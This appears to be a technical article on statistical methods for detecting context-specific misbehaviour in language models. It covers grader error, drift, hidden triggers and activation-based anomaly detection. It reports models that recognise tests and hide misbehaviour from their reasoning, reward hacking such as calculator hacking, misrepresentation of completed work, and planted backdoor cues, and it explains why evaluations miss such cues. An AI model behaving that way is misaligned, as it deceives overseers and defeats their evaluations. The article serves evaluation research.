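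In the newest published use, which is less reassuring, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and found 34 serious violations, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% for the models in the original sessions. Among tasks where neither Astra nor Sol showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious violations. OpenAI considers the judge's performance a better guide to realism than these rates, because several models had produced the original sessions. The judge picked Astra's simulated session 42.6% of the time.

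Excluding the tasks where a model mentions a test still leaves those where it recognises a test without saying so. The system card also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, saw Astra mention being evaluated in 41 to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Because of this and its short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests provide little evidence about Astra's alignment.

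### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Independent testers can't access private conversations, but they can run the same kind of simulation on public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Replaying WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would show less of a behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

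*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the analysis to five models. WildChat prompts reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the right rate, although the original conversations predate that model by more than a year. This supports the idea that old prompts can reveal a new model's faults. But predictions were off by as much as a factor of 11, even after excluding the most extreme 5%, and a behaviour must occur in about 0.003% of conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000.

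The prediction errors were about 37 times as large for six behaviours associated with agents, such as misrepresenting completed work, as for the others. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's reasoning, and hiding it from the grader roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

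Anyone looking for deviating contexts can group public conversations, such as those in WildChat, by subject, language or wording and check the labels, which outsiders can't do with OpenAI's aggregate rates. A tester who finds an exception can write new prompts for that context and measure directly how often the exception occurs there, even if WildChat doesn't reliably show how many people use the model that way.

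## What happens when the deviation is one the analysis cannot represent?

The methods for comparing contexts find differences only between contexts the tester listed, and only in behaviour the grader counts. An unmodelled deviation is one the analysis can't represent because of how it defines contexts, behaviours, errors or time. The results usually look normal even when one is present, so the tester has to check for such deviations separately.

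### A cue spread evenly over every context

Suppose that none of the 400 contexts in the running example deviates. Instead, a cue such as an unusual way of formatting a list appears in 1 conversation in 50, equally often in every context, and always triggers the behaviour. Conversations without the cue have the usual rate of 2%. The rate in every context is then

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 3.96%

With 100 conversations per context, the tester would see about 1,584 bad conversations in 40,000, and the highest count in any context would typically be 10 or 11. That is what 400 identical contexts with a rate of 3.96% would produce. The Bonferroni threshold for that rate is 14 bad conversations, and in 98% of samples no context would reach it. Ordinary shrinkage would move nearly every estimate to the average, and a tester using a spike-and-slab analysis would conclude that few or no contexts deviate.

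These conclusions about the contexts are correct, and more data would only confirm them. But about 800 of the 1,584 bad conversations contain the cue, so the developer could prevent about half the misbehaviour by fixing how the model responds to one kind of formatting. Dubiński and colleagues found a cue that could be spread across subjects in this way. In models trained on insecure code, the cue was a request to format answers as a Python string.

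The tester can check whether the residuals vary with features left out of the analysis. A conversation's residual is its outcome (1 if bad, 0 if not) minus the predicted rate. In the example, the residuals average 0.96 in conversations with the cue and −0.02 in the rest. A difference this large can be detected with little data. Even if the tester tries 1,000 features and applies the Bonferroni correction, a feature that appears in only four conversations would still be significant if all four were bad, because the chance of that at the predicted rate is 0.0396⁴, or about 1 in 400,000. The tester can only check features that have been recorded, but searches over prompt attributes can suggest which ones to record.

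Another check is to predict held-out data, but the prediction has to be compared with a better one. A tester who only fits the rates on half the conversations and predicts each context's count in the other half will find nothing wrong, because the rates really are equal. The tester could also train a classifier to predict bad responses from the prompt text, then compare the two models on held-out conversations using the log predictive score, which adds up the logarithms of the probabilities each model gave to the actual outcomes. Moon and colleagues used this score to compare models of earnings. In the example, the context rates would give the actual outcomes a typical (geometric mean) probability of 0.85, while a classifier that had learned the cue would give them 0.91.

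### Why one response per prompt isn't enough

A tester who can't guess the cue can still find out that some prompts are much riskier than others, but only by sampling more than one response to each prompt. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) gives the variance of an observed rate when a tester draws *n* prompts at random and samples *k* responses to each:

(μ − μ² − σ²)/(*nk*) + σ²/*n*

Here μ is the average elicitation probability and σ² is its variance between prompts. The first term comes from random sampling of responses and the second from the choice of prompts. If *k* is 1, the two σ² terms cancel and leave μ(1 − μ)/*n*, the ordinary binomial variance.

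If prompts are drawn independently and each gets one response, each response is bad with probability μ, the average failure rate over prompts. The number of bad responses is therefore exactly binomial, however much the prompts differ. A context in which every prompt has a 4% chance of a bad response gives the same distribution of counts as one in which 4% of prompts always fail and the rest never do.

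Sampling two responses per prompt separates these cases. The chance that both are bad is μ² + σ², by the same reasoning as for two conversations with one user. Suppose the tester uses the 40,000 conversations to sample two responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and every prompt without the cue has a 2% chance of a bad response. About 408 prompts would produce two bad responses, compared with 31 if all prompts were equally risky. About 400 of the 408 would contain the cue, so someone reading a dozen would probably notice it. If each prompt were sampled only once, only half of the bad conversations would contain the cue.

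Sampling 50 prompts twice instead of 100 prompts once makes the estimate of each context's rate less precise, raising its standard error from about 2.0 to 2.4 percentage points. Repeated failures also don't prove there is a single cue, since ordinary failures may come from a few difficult prompts that have nothing in common.

Longjohn and colleagues use repeated responses to compute a posterior for each prompt's elicitation probability. If the prior is a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and *r* of *n* responses are bad, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters α + *r* and β + *n* − *r*. The tester can then estimate how many prompts have an elicitation probability above some limit. This estimate depends heavily on the prior when there are few responses per prompt. If a tester samples 8,000 prompts five times each and uses a flat prior, the expected number of prompts above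 50% would be about 360, even though only the 160 prompts with the cue are above 50%. The estimate is too high because each of the thousands of harmless prompts has a small posterior probability of being above 50%, and these probabilities add up.

### A trigger in a small part of one context

A cue may also occur in only one context. Suppose it appears in 1 in 200 of that context's conversations and always triggers the behaviour. The cue raises the context's rate of the behaviour from 2% to 2.49%, and 61% of samples of 100 conversations don't contain it. Even with 10,000 conversations from that context, the number showing the behaviour would reach the Bonferroni threshold for 400 contexts only about 40% of the time.

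Sampling repeated responses works much better here too. If the tester spent the 10,000 conversations on two responses to each of 5,000 prompts, about 27 prompts would produce two bad responses, compared with 3 if all prompts were equally risky. But this requires prompts that contain the cue. If the cue appeared in 1 in a million conversations, the tester would almost certainly draw none.

### When the grader's errors differ between contexts

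A grader's errors can create a deviation that doesn't exist or hide one that does. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the relation between the true rate θ and the rate *p* that the grader reports:

*p* = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Sensitivity is the share of bad responses that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it passes. Suppose the grader makes no mistakes except in one dialect, where its specificity is 90%, so it wrongly flags 10% of harmless responses. If 2% of responses in that dialect are actually bad, the reported rate is 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98, or 11.8%. In the running example, this context would look almost exactly like a deviating one.

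The opposite error is harder to notice. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four open safety graders on 100 responses, half of them harmful, and on versions that a language model had rewritten as bullet points, news or stories without changing their meaning. A human grader's labels for the rewritten responses matched the original labels at least 99% of the time. The grader from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, missed 12% of the harmful responses in their original form and 36% when they were written as stories. WildGuard's miss rate rose from 2% to 12%. LLaMA Guard's fell slightly, but it wrongly flagged more harmless stories.

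A grader that misses 36% of bad responses in a storytelling context, and makes no other mistakes, would report a true rate of 12% as 7.7%. The chance of reaching the threshold of 10 cases would fall from 77% to 24%. False alarms can make this worse. The HarmBench grader wrongly flagged 22% of the harmless responses in their original form but only 14% of those written as stories. With these error rates, an ordinary context with a true rate of 2% would be reported at 23% and a storytelling context with a true rate of 12% at 20%, so the deviating context would look better than average. These error rates come from only 50 responses of each kind, chosen to compare graders, so false alarms may be much rarer in ordinary conversations.

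A tester who knows the error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

θ = (*p* + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both error rates from human-labelled responses. In the dialect example, a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 90% give the correct rate of 2%. But if the tester estimates the error rates from other contexts, where the grader is perfect, the corrected rate stays at 11.8%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses this correction to compare reviews of scientific papers, acknowledges that constant error rates are a plausible but untested assumption for part of its data.

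The correction also magnifies sampling error when the grader is weak, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. ShieldGemma, another grader that Eiras and colleagues tested, had a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 96% on the stories. The correction then divides by 0.26, which makes any error in the reported rate almost four times as large.

The tester therefore needs human labels from each context. Checking a deviation that the grader seems to have created takes few labels. In the dialect context, a person would regrade about 12 flagged responses and find about ten of them harmless. To find a hidden deviation, a person has to regrade responses that the grader passed. In the storytelling context with a reported rate of 7.7%, about 1 in 21 of these is bad, so a random sample of 20 has a 62% chance of containing at least one bad response. Sampling 20 responses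 in each of the 400 contexts would take 8,000 labels.

Adding another grader can help a tester choose where to use those labels. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared six models on about 350 safety prompts in six languages and found that the amount of disagreement depended on the safety criterion. Contexts where two graders often disagree are good candidates for human regrading, though both graders can also make the same mistake. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tests whether a calibration still holds on new data before applying it there, and a tester could do the same for each context.

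### Changes during or after the test

The calculations for the running example assume that the model stays the same while the tester collects the data. If an update halfway through raises the rate in four contexts from 2% to 12%, each of these contexts will have about 7 cases in 100 conversations and will reach the threshold of 10 cases only 16% of the time. If the tester works through the contexts one after another, an update can also create a false deviation, because the contexts tested later will differ from those tested earlier.

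A deployed model's behaviour can change over time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name in OpenAI's API, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual study, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one for safe encoding the next. This is a single case, and random sampling could also explain it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes that a different graphics chip or a request sent to a misconfigured server can change the output even if the model is the same.

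The usual check is to split the data by time. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, compares the first and second halves of the data for every combination of prompt and model, using three tests with a Bonferroni correction. Such a comparison detects large or widespread changes well but is weak for a single context. In the example with the update, a deviating context would typically show 1 case in the first half and 6 in the second, which has a p-value of about 11% before any correction. The tester could retest suspicious contexts with new conversations. Collecting conversations from all contexts in random order also prevents an update from affecting some contexts more than others.

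The grader can change as well. *MOSS* (2026), a system that monitors search and recommendation results, records the grader's identity and average scores in every run because a provider may replace the model behind a grader without notice. A tester can distinguish a change in the grader from a change in the tested model by keeping old responses and grading them again. If the new scores differ from the old ones by more than the grader's usual variation between runs, the grader has changed.

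### Behaviours nobody grades

If no grader checks for a behaviour, the data contain no record of it, so comparing residuals or time periods can't reveal it. *Test Before You Deploy* gives some mundane examples. One version of Claude wrote JavaScript instead of the requested Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data. A grader that checked only for insults or insecure code would have passed both.

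A person or another model therefore has to read responses without a fixed list of failures to look for, as in the comparisons between model versions and the searches of unhappy users' conversations described earlier. A person who reads 300 random conversations has a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of them, if it is visible in the text and they recognise it as a problem. To find behaviour limited to one context, the reader would need a sample from that context.

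### When too many contexts deviate

The analysis also fails if so many contexts deviate that they shift the estimate of the common rate. Suppose 160 of the 400 contexts have a rate of 12% and the other 240 have a rate of 2%. If the tester takes the average, 6%, as the common rate, the Bonferroni threshold rises from 10 cases to 17, and a context with a rate of 12% reaches it only 9% of the time. The tester would find about 14 of the 160.

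A predictive check easily reveals this problem. If all 400 contexts had a rate of 6%, only about 6 would show at most one case, whereas about 97 would in this example. A histogram of the counts would also have two peaks, near 2 and 12. The median count is 3, so the median estimates the common rate much better than the average does. If more than half of the contexts had a rate of 12%, the median would fail too, and it would be hard to justify calling 2% the common rate.

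If the rate of a behaviour rises by the same amount in every context, comparing contexts can't reveal it. The tester needs an outside reference, such as the previous version of the model.

### Testing for a change in overall behaviour

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, developed a test that compares two versions of a model without a list of contexts. Both versions answer the same random prompts, and a grader scores each answer from 0 to 1. A small neural network, φ, learns from earlier prompts which scores are typical of each version, and the test uses it to bet on the next prompt. The bettor starts with $1. After each prompt, the test multiplies the bettor's money by

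(1 + φ(old version's score) − φ(new version's score))/exp(ε)

where ε is the amount of change that the tester is willing to tolerate. The bettor's money is an e-value, like those that Madras and colleagues use. If the versions differ by no more than ε, the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, so the tester can stop and report a change as soon as it does.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training, saving ten versions of each during the process. When ε was zero and the behaviour measured was toxicity, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. When both sets of answers came from the same model, it detected a change less than 5% of the time. In another experiment, it told two models' translations apart in nearly every run after 100 prompts.

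The researchers warn that the test is not designed for highly isolated changes. To see how large this limitation is in the running example, suppose the old version has a rate of 2% everywhere. The table shows roughly how many prompts a bettor making the best possible bets would need to reach $20 in three cases, with ε at zero. The real test would need more prompts because it has to learn how to bet.

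| Change in the new version | New rate | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 400 contexts rise to 12% | 2.1% overall | 240,000 |
| A cue in 1 of 50 conversations always triggers the behaviour | 3.96% overall | 890 |
| A context rises to 12%, and the tester tests it alone | 12% in that context | 72 |

The test therefore works well for the cue that comparisons between contexts miss, but badly for the four contexts they usually find. It shows only that the behaviour has become more common, so the tester still has to find the cue. It also needs a grader for the behaviour. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a related system that repeatedly sends a fixed set of prompts to a model and compares the distribution of its outputs over time.

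### Looking for anomalies inside the model

A model that reacts to a cue may process the prompt differently even if no grader detects anything wrong with the response. Some methods therefore examine the model's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes while processing text. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested whether unusual activations reveal unusual behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others. The topics included arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text.

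The detectors learned what normal activations look like from easy questions with four of the "correct" names. The researchers then tested them on hard questions with new names of both kinds. One of the simplest detectors calculates how far a prompt's activations *x* lie from the average *m* of the normal ones, using the Mahalanobis distance:

√((*x* − *m*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *m*))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the normal activations, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where normal activations vary little.

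The researchers measured how often a random prompt that triggered the faulty rule got a higher anomaly score than a random normal prompt, where guessing would give 50%. The best detectors trained only on normal examples averaged 85% for Mistral and 76% for Llama. Detectors that could also use the unlabelled test prompts reached 94% and 79%. Results varied widely by subject. On arithmetic, the detectors averaged 86 to 97%, but for Llama they scored close to 50% on city populations and sentiment, even though Llama had learned the faulty rule in both. No detector worked for every model and subject. Detection was mostly easier in an earlier version of the task with only one name of each kind, probably because the detectors partly recognised the name itself.

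Even a score of 85% isn't enough to find rare cues. Suppose the anomaly scores for prompts with and without the cue follow normal distributions with equal spread, and the tester sets the threshold so that 1% of prompts without the cue exceed it. About 20% of prompts with the cue would then exceed it. If 1 prompt in 50 contains the cue, about 28% of the flagged prompts will contain it, but if only 1 in 10,000 does, that share falls to about 0.2%.

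Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare the suspect model with a public model that they assume is clean. They fine-tune the public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The public model doesn't learn the suspect's reactions to cues missing from those prompts, so the two models' activations should differ most on prompts that contain such a cue or something similar. They measure this difference on 518 groups of ten prompts each.

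One test used a model trained to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The group of prompts about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average group, although those prompts expressed no obsession. A group about obsession with some other fictional series scored just under 3. Among 518 groups, one or two would score that high by chance, so only the Harry Potter group stands out clearly. The method also gave strong signals for several hidden behaviours that other researchers had planted, but a weaker signal for political censorship in released Chinese models. Questions on sensitive Chinese subjects stood out for Qwen2.5 but not for a 7B model from DeepSeek.

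The researchers wrote some of the 518 groups to be close to the planted cues, so the results probably overstate what a tester would find with a general set of prompts. If the cue is an arbitrary string of characters, there are no similar prompts that could reveal it. The method would probably also miss the evenly spread cue from the start of this section. A cue in 1 conversation in 50 would occur about 200 times in 10,000 ordinary prompts, so the clean model could learn to imitate the reaction to it. This method, importance sampling and the detectors of Johnston and colleagues all need access to the model's internals. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that finding nothing does not prove that there is no hidden behaviour.

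### What can "no deviation found" claim?

A tester who finds no deviating contexts can report how large a deviation the test would probably have detected. In the running example, the tester could write: "We tested 400 listed contexts with 100 random conversations each. We would have flagged a context 77% of the time if its graded rate were 12%, and less than 1% of the time if its rate were 4%." Flagging nothing is good evidence that the list did not contain four contexts with a rate of 12%, because the test would have missed all four only 0.3% of the time. It is much weaker evidence against a single such context, which the test would have missed 23% of the time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that none of the studies of change over time that it reviews states the smallest change it could have measured.

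The claim applies only to the behaviours graded, the source of the prompts, and the model version tested. It also depends on the grader's sensitivity in each context, which is the share *s* of bad responses it catches. Seeing no cases in *N* conversations gives an upper bound on the true rate of about 3/(*sN*) instead of 3/*N*. With 100 conversations and a sensitivity of 20%, the bound is about 15% instead of 3%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of graders for customer-transaction agents, points out that a reported rate of 0% gives no upper bound if nobody has measured the sensitivity against human labels.

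Sampling one conversation per prompt can't support any claim about cues in the prompts, but sampling each of 20,000 prompts twice could. If every prompt without a cue has a 2% chance of a bad response, this test has about an 80% chance of detecting a cue that appears in 1 in 2,200 prompts and always triggers a bad response.
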